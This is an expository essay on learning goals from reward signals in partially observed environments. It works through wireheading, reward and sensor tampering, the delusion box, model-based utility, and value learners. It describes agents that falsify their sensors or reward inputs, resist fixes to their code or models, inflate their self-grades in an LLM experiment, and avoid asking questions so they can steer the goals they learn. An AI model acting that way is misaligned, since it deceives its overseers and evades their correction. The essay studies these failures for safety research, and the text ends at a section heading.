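# Learning Goals from Reward Signals in a Partly Observed World, and Tying Them to What Designers Care About

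## How an agent can learn a goal from what it observes

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for getting a machine, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts on its surroundings, receives an observation, and acts again. Its policy is the rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual objective as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The rewards are numbers that a reward function assigns to what happens. In the textbook setting, a programmer writes this function before the agent starts acting.

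A reward function is hard to write because designers tend to test it against the situations they have in mind, and it can then produce bad behaviour in others, such as on a type of terrain nobody thought about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that the agent treat the written function as evidence of what the designer wants, and infer the real objective from it. Other designs use answers to questions, human ratings or recordings of human behaviour as evidence. These are all forms of value learning, in which the agent starts without knowing the reward function, infers it from evidence, and acts on the result. The unknown function can also be a utility function, which rates outcomes directly and does not arrive as a signal.

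But the agent gets only the evidence, so whether it learns the goal its designers intended depends on how that evidence relates to their wishes and how the agent interprets it.

### A world with no reward in it

The standard model of an agent that observes only part of the world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A state is the full condition of the world at one step, including any unobserved parts. An observation is what the agent receives at that step, and several different states can produce the same observation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If every observation identifies the state, the model reduces to a plain Markov decision process (MDP). Murphy notes that people often assume this for simplicity.

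To study an agent that has no goal yet, Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, takes a POMDP and removes the reward function. Six parts remain:

- a finite set of states
- a finite set of actions
- a finite set of observations
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action
- an observation rule Ω(o | s), the probability of each observation given the state
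- a starting distribution T₀ over the first state

Each step runs the same way. The agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state according to T, and the agent receives an observation according to Ω. The state itself stays hidden. What the agent accumulates is a history h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ, the sequence of its actions and observations, and a policy π turns any history into probabilities for the next action. Together, the policy and the environment fix how likely each history is:

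P(h | π) = Σ T₀(s₀) · ∏ₖ π(aₖ | hₖ₋₁) · T(sₖ | sₖ₋₁, aₖ) · Ω(oₖ | sₖ)

Here hₖ₋₁ is the history before step k, and the sum runs over every sequence of states consistent with the history. There may be many such sequences, and they may differ in ways the designers care about a lot.

### Putting the goal back as something to learn

Value learning adds a set of candidate reward functions and a goal posterior, P(R | h), which gives the probability of each candidate R after history h. Stuart Armstrong treats this as a definition of reward learning in general. An algorithm might ask people questions or watch them work, but it ends up with probabilities over the candidates that depend on the history.

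Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use candidates that score a complete history in one go. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

For one complete history, the inner sum is the average of the candidates' scores, weighted by the posterior. The outer sum averages these results over all histories, weighted by their probability under the policy.

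The posterior in this formula is the one the agent will hold after the complete history, so the value of an action taken now depends on a goal the agent may not have learned yet. The essay *Reward function learning: the learning process* concludes that, in general, the agent needs the whole episode to assess any single action. The policy also appears twice in the formula, because it affects both what happens and, through the history, which goal comes out as probable. An agent can therefore gain by altering the evidence for its goal, like a child who asks whichever parent will give the convenient answer.

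If the posterior is the same for every history, so that P(R | h) = p(R), the inner sum becomes R̄(h) = Σ p(R) R(h), a mixture of the candidate reward functions with fixed weights. The value of a policy is then Σ P(h | π) R̄(h), the ordinary reinforcement learning objective with R̄ as the reward function. The agent therefore acts as if its goal were hard-coded, even though it is formally uncertain about the reward. For example, if one candidate gives 2 for cooking only, the other gives 1 for washing only, and each keeps a probability of one half, then cooking scores 1 and washing scores 0.5, so the agent always cooks, whatever anyone asks for.

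A learned goal has to vary with the history, which contains only actions and observations. The agent chooses its own actions, so if its posterior over goals varied with those alone, it would be picking its goal rather than learning it. Information about what the designers want therefore has to come from the observations.

Observations can change what a value learner pursues, even though every value learner has a fixed goal in one sense. Armstrong and colleagues show that one can fold the posterior into the scores by defining a single function, Σ_R P(R | h) R(h), which the value learner maximises. This function is fixed, but its value can depend on the observations in the history. For example, "Cook if the owner asks for cooking, wash if the owner asks for washing" is one fixed function, and the owner still decides what happens. With a constant posterior, the owner's request makes no difference.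 The designers do, however, fix the whole rule that leads from evidence to goals in advance.

### A robot and a note

*Reward function learning: the learning process* gives the example of a household robot whose owner wants either cooking or washing, with equal probability. The owner's wish is part of the hidden state, and the robot can learn it only by going to the owner's room. Suppose the robot can instead read a note that is right 90% of the time.

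There are two candidates. R_cook gives 1 if the robot cooks and 0 if it washes, and R_wash gives the reverse. Before reading, each has probability 0.5. If the note reads "cook", Bayes' rule gives

P(R_cook | note reads "cook") = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

and a note that reads "wash" gives R_wash the same 0.9. The two notes are equally likely, so a robot that reads the note and acts on it has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9. A robot that cooks without reading gets 0.5. Reading the note and cooking anyway also earns 0.5, since the note agrees with the plan half the time (worth 0.9) and disagrees the other half (worth 0.1).

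The difference of 0.4 is the value of reading the note, so the robot should accept any delay or effort that lowers the value by less than that. This incentive to look for evidence follows from the value formula, without any separately programmed curiosity, provided the evidence can move the posterior. If the note is right only half the time, the posterior stays at 0.5, reading the note adds no value, and the robot is back to a fixed mixture.

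### What a goal is about and what counts as evidence for it

The owner in this example cares about dinner, which is part of the state of the world, whereas the note is an observation. It would be easy to build a robot that confuses the two, because a reward function needs some input and observations are what the robot has. In Stuart Armstrong's 2017 version, the candidate reward functions take observations as input. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two cases. It calls a goal subjective when the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and objective when the preferences belong to a designer with a separate stream of experience. Most practical cases are objective in this sense, and the agent's observations may not include what the designer cares about.

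An agent can pursue a goal about states even when it can't observe them directly. It uses its history and a world model, its internal representation of how the world is and how it changes, to compute a belief b(s), the probability of each state s. It then scores its situation by the expected reward Σ b(s) r(s, a), where a is its action. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) uses this construction and explains why a reward function that depends only on the latest observation is inadequate. Two histories can end in the same observation but lead to different beliefs, and so to different expected rewards, yet such a function must score them the same.

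In one experiment in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026), planners had to keep an agent with noisy sensors in the middle of a hallway. The mix of observations was the same whether the agent was certain it was in the middle or had no idea where it was. The planner with rewards on observations could not distinguish these situations and kept pressing reset unnecessarily. The planner with rewards on learned states kept the agent in the middle, but only once its estimates of how the world changes had started to settle.

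Goals about states are only as good as the world model. Zolnouri and Cayci trace how an error in the model leads to errors in the beliefs and then in the learned reward. Each step introduces a new error, and in general the belief calculation can amplify it. Their guarantee that the error stays bounded requires the influence of past hidden states to fade quickly enough, which doesn't happen in many real environments.

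*A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* notes that an agent that computes its own reward from perception may mistakenly reward itself for reaching a location when it has misperceived where it is. Such an honest mistake differs from wireheading, which means obtaining high reward by changing the reward signal or its inputs instead of the outcome they were meant to measure. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre through electrodes and forgot to eat. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) models wireheading with a true utility u*(s) for each state s and a delusion function d that distorts it, so that the agent receives only r = d(u*(s)). The agent's actions can change both the state and d.

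*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, for instance by rewriting the program that computes it, from tampering with the function's input. In a hypothetical example of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

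In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove that an agent rewarded on observations will choose interference whenever an action available in every state produces the maximum reward of 1 and honest work produces at most r, where r is below 1. The advantage is at least 1 − r, however heavily the agent discounts the future. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so their experiment is more informative. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade themselves. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward on summarisation rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was near 0.05. With an outside reward, both were near 0.20.

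A comparison group also graded itself, but training ignored the grades. On summarisation, its grades still exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when grades affected the reward. So more than half of the inflation looks like overconfidence, and the rest comes from control over the reward.

### The rule that designers still write

Value learning moves the hand-written part of the goal elsewhere but doesn't remove it. In the robot example, that part is the 90% figure.

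The robot can't learn that figure from the notes alone. Suppose it collects two independent notes about each day's wish. If each note is right 90% of the time, the two agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of days. They agree just as often if each is right only 10% of the time, and every other pattern in the notes is the same too, so the robot can't tell whether the notes are usually right or usually wrong, however many it collects. It needs another source of evidence, such as the owner's face at dinner, and then somebody has to specify how faces relate to wishes.

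Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent's data never include the intended reward, so the agent cannot learn from data how likely each piece of evidence is under each possible goal. The designer has to specify those likelihoods. Designers often assume that people act roughly rationally in pursuit of what they want. That may describe ordinary behaviour tolerably well, but it does not cover evidence that the agent has tampered with.

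A learning process can also meet formal conditions for good behaviour and still learn the wrong goal. *Reward function learning: the learning process* points out that "learn what the adult wants, and do the opposite" meets the same formal conditions as "learn what the adult wants, and do it". A robot with the reversed rule would read "wash", assign 0.9 to R_cook, and cook. It would compute an expected value of 0.9 for itself, while the owner would get the right chore 10% of the time.

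*Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's earlier value learner, describes a benefit of a fixed rule. The agent's goal changes through an abstract calculation on its history, so no physical act can simply overwrite it, which rules out traditional wireheading. However, the rule itself may still be wrong.

A learned evaluation is grounded when it tracks the outcomes designers care about, and not only the evidence of them. An agent's goal is therefore grounded when the rule from evidence to goals is correct, including in situations the agent itself brings about. Armstrong and colleagues concede that grounding a goal may be a deep problem. If the learning process is "asking a parent", somebody has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms of the agent's observations, and they leave that outside the scope of their paper.

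### Three limits on sight

The difficulty of grounding depends a good deal on who can see what. The agent may not see the whole state. A robot, for example, might not see what is behind a wall. For a chatbot, as Zolnouri and Cayci note, the hidden part includes the user's beliefs, intentions and mood, while the system receives text and clicks.

The agent may also be unable to see the reward. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) remarks that researchers studying reinforcement learning in POMDPs always implicitly assume that the observations include the rewards. Zolnouri and Cayci drop this assumption: their agent has no access to rewards and must reconstruct them from human preferences between pairs of recorded behaviours. An agent in this position cannot check its idea of the goal against the rewards it receives.

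Finally, the human judge may not see what happened. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent and the reward function to receive different observations of the same state, and find that this strengthens the incentive to tamper. An agent that shares its sensors with the reward function harms its own planning if it corrupts them, whereas an agent with separate sensors can corrupt the reward function's sensors without that harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on a reward function fitted to human comparisons of its behaviour, the separate sensor is a person. Raters who see only a tidy account of each finished job can compare the accounts but not the work itself.

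## An agent rewarded for what its camera shows

The simplest way to reward a robot that has a camera is to score each picture it takes. Alex Turner (2019), in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, argues that this can fail however wisely the designer chooses the scores. Suppose the designer has a magical function that returns the score a moral and intelligent person would give any picture after long thought. The same picture can still come from many different states of the world. A black picture might come from a dark room or a broken camera, and a picture of people dying might be real or a good forgery. Nobody can score such pictures properly, because the pictures don't show which of these is true.

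A reward on single pictures can still produce good behaviour, but the designer has to work out how a capable agent would obtain the highly rated ones, which depends on the agent's options. One of Turner's examples is a reward that counts blue pixels. An agent that can see blue only by looking at blue objects will look at them, while one that can show itself a solid blue image forever will do that instead. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the designer can't judge it without knowing how the world responds to the agent's actions. Even without tampering with anything, the agent could get a high reward by parking in front of a blue wall.

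Turner qualifies this argument. Basing the reward on the last few pictures together doesn't seem to help unless the number of pictures is enormous, though very rich observations would probably ease the problem. The problem goes away if the agent observes the full state. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, some reward function on single states then makes good behaviour the only optimal behaviour. The argument also doesn't cover methods in which people grade whole recordings, since a recording can show how the robot came to be looking at blue.

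Turner has since marked the essay "No longer endorsed", because it treats a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal. The newer view is that reward in many training methods works more like a setting for how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. This is a good reason not to infer a trained network's goal from its reward function. This objection weakens the argument less for agents that actually calculate which actions lead to the most reward, and much of the theory of tampering is about such agents.

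### Blue blocks and blue paint

Suppose the designers want a robot to gather the blue blocks in a room, and they give it a reward of 1 if its camera shows a blue picture and 0 otherwise. When the robot tries to gather the blocks, it succeeds 90% of the time, and the picture is blue if it succeeds and not blue if it fails. The robot also has a pot of blue paint, and if it covers the lens with paint, the picture is always blue.

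A second robot has the same camera and the same paint, but its designers put the value on the state: 1 if the blocks are together, 0 if not. It can't see the state directly, so it uses its belief. Before doing anything, it gives a probability of 0.02 that the blocks already happen to lie together. If it paints the lens and then sees blue, Bayes' rule gives

P(together | blue, painted) = (1 × 0.02) / (1 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98) = 0.02

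The picture would be blue either way, so it carries no information and the belief stays where it was.

| Plan | Expected reward on the picture | Expected value on the believed state |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the blocks | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Paint the lens | 1 | 0.02 |

The first robot paints and the second gathers. Without the paint, both would gather, so a designer who tested the first robot in a room without paint would have found nothing wrong with it.

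The second robot behaves well only if its world model includes the fact that paint on the lens makes pictures blue. A robot whose model left out paint could explain a blue picture only by gathered blocks, and the same calculation would give (1 × 0.02) / (1 × 0.02 + 0 × 0.98) = 1. After a few tries, it would conclude that painting the lens is an effective way to gather blocks.

### The delusion box

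Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what extremely capable agents would do if they could rewrite their own input. They modelled their agents on AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for it. Simple worlds therefore count for more. Its prediction is the weighted mixture

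ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

where each a is an action and each e is a percept, meaning an observation together with a reward. AIXI picks the action that leads to the highest expected total reward under this mixture, taking its own best later choices into account.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is useful for asking what a perfect reward maximiser would do. AIXI treats itself as outside its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game.

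The delusion box lets the agent alter its own observations. It sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program d, which the box runs on the incoming observation. If the world produces o, the agent receives d(o). At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged.

A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it programs the box to write the maximum, 1, in that place. It does have to believe that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box and r̄ the reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P. Declining to use it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), because even in a world without the box the reward can't exceed 1. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will use the box at the latest when

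P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

That probability is two thirds when r̄ = 0.5 and about 91% when r̄ = 0.9. An agent that earns more reward honestly needs to be surer before it uses the box, but as long as its honest reward is below 1, it will use the box once it is sure enough. The agent can leave the rest of the observation untouched, so it still sees the world clearly while ignoring what its designers wanted. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, except that the agent's reasoning stays intact.

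The goal-seeking agent scores only once, when its observations pass a fixed test, and each step of delay halves the score. Suppose the real task takes 10 steps and the box can fake passing observations in 3. Faking then has the higher expected score if the agent thinks the probability that the box works is above 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent earns a point for every observation it predicts correctly, and a box that always outputs the same thing is very easy to predict. To use the box this way, both agents have to overwrite the observations they receive from the world, so they can no longer see what is happening there.

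The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, has a reason to keep the delusion box off and look outside. It gains by ruling out possible worlds, and the box returns only what the agent programmed into it, which doesn't help it work out which of the many worlds containing a delusion box it lives in. Ring and Orseau argue this for an optimal version that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to act similarly. They call their results "statements" with "arguments", and don't claim full proofs for all of them.

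They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This recommendation is odd if the goal is to gather blocks, because the agent looks at the real world to gain information and would move the blocks only if it expected to learn something by doing so.

Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-seeking agent then acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. The box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, so the agent can lose reward only if something replaces the program that switches the box on. An agent that has given up on its task can therefore still have reasons to act in the world, including to resist people who might want to fix it.

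### A utility function on the world model

The agents that fall for the box all compute their utility from observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes computing it from the agent's world model, in two steps. First the agent learns a model q from its history h. Then it averages over the hidden states z that the model considers possible:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

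This is a belief-weighted average like the one for goals about states, with u_q rating the states in the agent's learned model.

Hibbard gives two worked examples with true-or-false variables. In the second, the hidden variable is like a lamp behind a window. Every fourth step, the lamp is randomly set to on or off, and it stays that way until the next setting. The agent can close a shutter over the window and display either "on" or "off" on the shutter. At each step, the agent also guesses what the lamp's setting will be one step later, and earns 1 if the guess is correct.

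1. During a training period, the agent follows a temporary utility function and learns how the world works. If it closes the shutter briefly and opens it again, the lamp's earlier setting reappears. Something other than the display must have stored that setting, so the model needs a separate variable for the lamp.
2. The agent switches to its permanent utility function. The designers wrote this before anyone knew what the model would look like, and it refers to "the environment variable that is observed". The agent finds that this description fits the lamp variable.
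3. With the shutter open, the agent can predict the lamp on three steps out of four, and on the fourth it is right half the time. Its average utility is (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.
4. With the shutter closed, the agent loses track of the lamp, and in the long run its guesses are right half the time. Its average utility drops to 0.5, so it leaves the shutter open.

If the designers had scored the guess against whatever appears in the window, the agent could have closed the shutter, displayed its own guess and earned a reward of 1 at every step. The world and the available actions are the same in both versions.

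In both examples, the agent keeps watching because its utility depends on estimating the state accurately. Hibbard points out an exception. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it gains nothing from further observation. It also has no reason to delude itself.

An agent might also get around a sensible utility function by replacing it. Hibbard proves that this agent won't, assuming that it changes itself only for a strict improvement, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that the environment can't read or write its program. The agent judges any replacement by its present utility function, and by that standard an agent with different values does no better. A later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013), gives a personal version of the argument. A person who expects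 drug addiction to destroy their health and relationships has reasons to avoid it, and those reasons concern the world as the person understands it.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

Hibbard's proofs about the box cover two small worlds. Everitt and colleagues looked for the general conditions under which the idea works. They write the observation as Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ contains the facts that matter for the task and Θₜ describes how those facts show up in the observation. Turning the camera changes Θₜ in a way designers expect, but an agent tampers with the reward function's input when it moves Θₜ outside the range the designers intended.

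In their example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. It sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. By stepping on a special square, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens. It gets the highest reward by adding four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear.

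If the reward instead depends on the agent's belief state, its internal summary of everything it has seen and done, the pictures no longer earn reward. The agent knows that it taped them up, so an accurate belief state still has the real diamonds where they were.

The predictive model that produces the beliefs is then another possible target. Everitt and colleagues compare two kinds of planner. One takes into account that its later choices will depend on whatever model it has by then, so it may have a motive to protect its present model from change. That could be awkward for designers who want to retrain it. The other plans as though its present model will guide all its later choices, and it has no motive to influence the model. That result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

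Even then, Everitt and colleagues count the problem as solved only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly. If it misinterprets some belief states, the agent can earn reward by getting into those. The belief state also has to contain the relevant facts, and training a model to predict observations guarantees this only for facts that could show up in a future observation. In the grid world, facts about the real diamonds can show up because the agent can clear its lens. If the pictures were impossible to remove, the real diamonds would not affect anything the agent saw from then on, and nothing in the training would lead the model to track them.

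These results concern what an agent has a motive to do, and an imperfectly trained agent may not follow its motives. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, ran an experiment that separates having a motive from acting on it. Small agents had to solve tasks such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. Besides the reward for the task, they received a reward for relieving three artificial needs. Some of the agents could tamper with the input to this second reward by pressing a button that reset the needs to zero.

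Pressing the button could never earn the agent much reward. The extra reward at each step is the fall in a total drive D, the sum of the squared needs, so over an episode it adds up to the starting drive minus the final drive. With three needs starting at 0.5, that is at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, whatever the agent does. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that every one could be solved in a way that gave a total reward above 0.75. In the best plans, the agent pressed the button once or twice and then did the task.

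The trained agents mostly failed to do the task. In the door task, 2 of 80 runs succeeded with the button available, against 71 of 80 without it. The agents' choices stayed close to random, so the easy reward seems to have kept them from learning the task rather than led them to plan to cheat. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, every run succeeded. The agents saw only part of the grid, while Metoyer worked out the best plans for an agent that sees all of it. Still, the result fits Turner's later warning that the best policy under a reward function can be a poor guide to what training produces. It also means that a design that removes the motive to tamper needs testing in practice.

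### Utility over whole histories

Designers could also compute the reward from the full history. Everitt and colleagues note that this can always prevent input tampering if some fixed way of behaving reliably does the task, because the reward function can reward only that behaviour. In their grid, it would reward an agent for taking one step up and one step right, then stopping. Designers who know the right moves in advance could just program them, so this result mostly shows that a suitable reward function exists.

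In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a general utility function over histories and work out the consequences. They are partly motivated by safety. A perfect maximiser of external rewards would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give, so a theory of agents whose goals users can specify would be useful.

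Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a button that yields utility 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. Pressing it eventually is better than never pressing it, but waiting one more step is always better. They rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future can change the total utility only slightly.

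A second difficulty is that some of the programs in AIXI's mixture of hypotheses stop producing percepts after a while, and the probabilities they give to the possible next percepts then add up to less than 1. One can read the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it's just as natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next, and to score each policy by the worst way of assigning the missing probability.

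The choice between these readings can reverse what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 pays 1 and is safe, while action 2 pays 2 but ends the interaction half the time, before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t count for 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth

Σₜ 2^(−t) · 2 · 2^(−t) = 2/3

if the missing probability means death, so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 per step, because 1 is the lowest reward in this world. That adds Σₜ 2^(−t) · (1 − 2^(−t)) = 2/3, for a total of 4/3, and the agent takes the risky action. Wyeth and Hutter don't know of strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they are also unsure that ignorance justifies assuming the worst.

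### Writing the function for an unfamiliar model

A function over histories can penalise painting the lens, because histories include the agent's actions. But the designer has to write that function, which means defining "the blocks are together" in terms of long strings of actions and pictures, including strings no one has thought of. A world model is meant to make this easier by describing the world in terms closer to blocks. AIXI's model hardly helps, because it is a mixture of arbitrary programs, and no two of them have to represent a block in the same way.

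A single learned model has a milder form of the problem. Everitt and colleagues imagine one model that stores 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another that stores the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if it were used with the second. A designer could notice the swap with two numbers, but this would be harder if the belief state were the internal state of a neural network, which is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Everitt and colleagues say that belief states are interpretable "at least in principle", because an agent that doesn't modify its model keeps a stable relationship between states and beliefs. Designers may still not know what that relationship is.

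Hibbard hoped to avoid this problem with descriptions that the agent matches to its own model, as in the lamp example. Someone might write "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent would have to find John Smith and his health in the model it has learned. Hibbard admits that a description may match nothing in the model, or several things at once, but expects designers of advanced agents to know enough about the world to write descriptions that work.

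In the 2013 note, Hibbard responds to a related worry, that the method needs an accurate model, by saying that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. In his example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This reply covers only models that predict badly. A model can predict every picture correctly and still have no single variable that corresponds to "healthy" or "together", and in that case better prediction won't help the designers choose which of its numbers to reward. They would need a way to find the concept inside the learned model, or a way for the agent to learn the utility function from evidence.

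## A chess player that learns what winning means from its rewards

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that learns its utility function from evidence. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) credits Dewey with the first formal treatment of the problem of getting an agent to do what its user intends. Dewey considers three rules for choosing an action a. In each, P(h | a) is the probability that the complete history will be h if the agent takes action a now and follows the same rule afterwards.

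1. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, Σₕ P(h | a) · (r₁ + … + rₘ). This is ordinary reinforcement learning, and such an agent has a motive to use a delusion box.
2. The agent maximises a fixed utility function of the history, Σₕ P(h | a) · U(h). The designers have to write U themselves.
3. The agent maximises expected utility over a pool of candidate utility functions, Σₕ P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h). The designers supply the pool and the rule for the goal posterior P(U | h).

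Dewey calls an agent that follows the last rule a value learner. Its formula has the general form for value learning, so it scores each possible future using the posterior over goals it will hold in that future. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows why this matters with a thought experiment called "Cake or Death", after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent gives probability one half to a utility function that counts cakes and one half to a utility function that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which utility function is right.

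If the agent scores the future with its present probabilities, asking is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. A value learner expects to care fully about cakes if the answer is "cake" and fully about deaths if the answer is "death". Asking is therefore worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 to the value learner, so it asks.

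### Dewey's claim about steering

An agent that scores the future by its future goal might try to acquire an easy goal. Dewey claims that it can't do this if its beliefs obey probability theory. For any candidate U, averaging over everything the agent might observe after action a gives

Σₕ P(h | a) · P(U | h) = P(U | a) = P(U)

The first equality is the law of total probability. The second holds if the truth about U doesn't depend on what the agent does. An action can then give the agent information about its goal, but the agent can't expect that information to favour any particular candidate.

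A variation on Cake or Death shows how this can fail. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will answer "cake". Asking is then worth 1, because the agent will bake one cake and value it fully. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent avoids the question and causes three deaths. Armstrong notes that if the agent could instead bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

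The fault is in the rule P(U | h), which updates when the agent hears the answer but not when it knows what the answer will be. The average probability of the cake function is 1 if the agent asks and 0.5 if it doesn't, so no single prior P(U) fits both actions. *Cake, or death!*, an essay on the same example, concludes that the agent can't steer its learning if its prior over goals is well defined regardless of its actions. Dewey's formula allows any rule P(U | h), including rules without such a prior, so the designers have to make sure that theirs has one.

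*Value learners & wireheading* suggests checking a design by asking whether the agent would get positive expected utility from pressing a hypothetical button that rewrites human brains. If humans supply the evidence about the goal and the agent would press the button, the design has a problem.

### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* applies Dewey's idea to an ordinary reward signal. In their running example, an agent plays chess without knowing at first which positions count as wins. A judge watches the board and gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and the agent uses these rewards to infer what the judge values. The designers could control this agent as easily as they control a reinforcement learner, by rewarding it when they are satisfied, but it would care about the state of the board rather than the reward itself.

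The judge's utility function u* gives each state its true reward, and the agent sees only the observed reward r, which the delusion d may have distorted. An honest sensor leaves the number unchanged, while a sensor stuck at 1 turns every number into 1. The condition of the sensor is part of the state. The agent has two separate beliefs:

- Belief B concerns which reward the agent will see. It consists of B(s | a), the probability of each state after an action, and B(r | s), the probability of each observed reward in a state.
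- Belief C concerns which utility function is true. It starts as a prior C(u) over the candidates.

Belief C also implies a prediction about rewards. C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidates that give state s the value r. Everitt and Hutter assume that B and C predict the same rewards whenever the sensor is honest. If the sensor is stuck at 1, B predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but C may still assign a low probability to the state being worth 1.

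The agent can't see the true reward, so it updates C as though the observed reward were the true one. Candidates that don't fit the reward drop to zero, and the others grow in proportion:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) / C(r | s) if u(s) = r, and 0 otherwise

The value of an action is then the expected utility under this updated belief:

V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) · Σ_r B(r | s) · Σ_u C(u | s, r) · u(s)

### Losing with a falsified sensor

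Suppose the agent can bring about a neutral result or a loss, and can also set its sensor as it likes. The two candidate utility functions, u₁ and u₂, both give 0 to the neutral result, but u₁ gives −1 to a loss and u₂ gives 1. The true function is u₁, and the agent already gives it more weight, with C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3.

If the agent stays neutral with an honest sensor, it sees a 0. Both candidates fit, so its belief doesn't change, and the value is 0.

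If it loses with an honest sensor, it expects to see −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. If it sees −1, it will be sure of u₁ and value the loss at −1. If it sees 1, it will be sure of u₂ and value the loss at 1. The expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3.

If it loses with the sensor stuck at 1, it is certain to see a 1. Only u₂ gives a loss the value 1, so

C(u₂ | loss, 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1

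and the value is 1 × u₂(loss) = 1. The agent therefore prefers to lose and falsify its sensor. It doesn't value the number on the sensor for its own sake. It has arranged to receive evidence that the judge wants it to lose, and it counts the loss as a success by that standard.

The same thing happens in general, because the value formula reduces to ordinary reward maximisation. After a reward r in state s, the only candidates left are those with u(s) = r. They all give the state the same value, so their average is also r:

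Σ_u C(u | s, r) · u(s) = r

Substituting this into the value formula gives V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) Σ_r B(r | s) · r, which is the expected observed reward. The agent's inference about the judge therefore has no effect on its behavior.

The reduction requires at least one candidate to fit the reward. If the agent stays neutral and fakes a 1, neither u₁ nor u₂ fits, and the update divides zero by zero. Everitt and Hutter assign the neutral result a value of 0 for every sensor setting, but their formula is undefined in this case.

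### Allowing only actions on which the two beliefs agree

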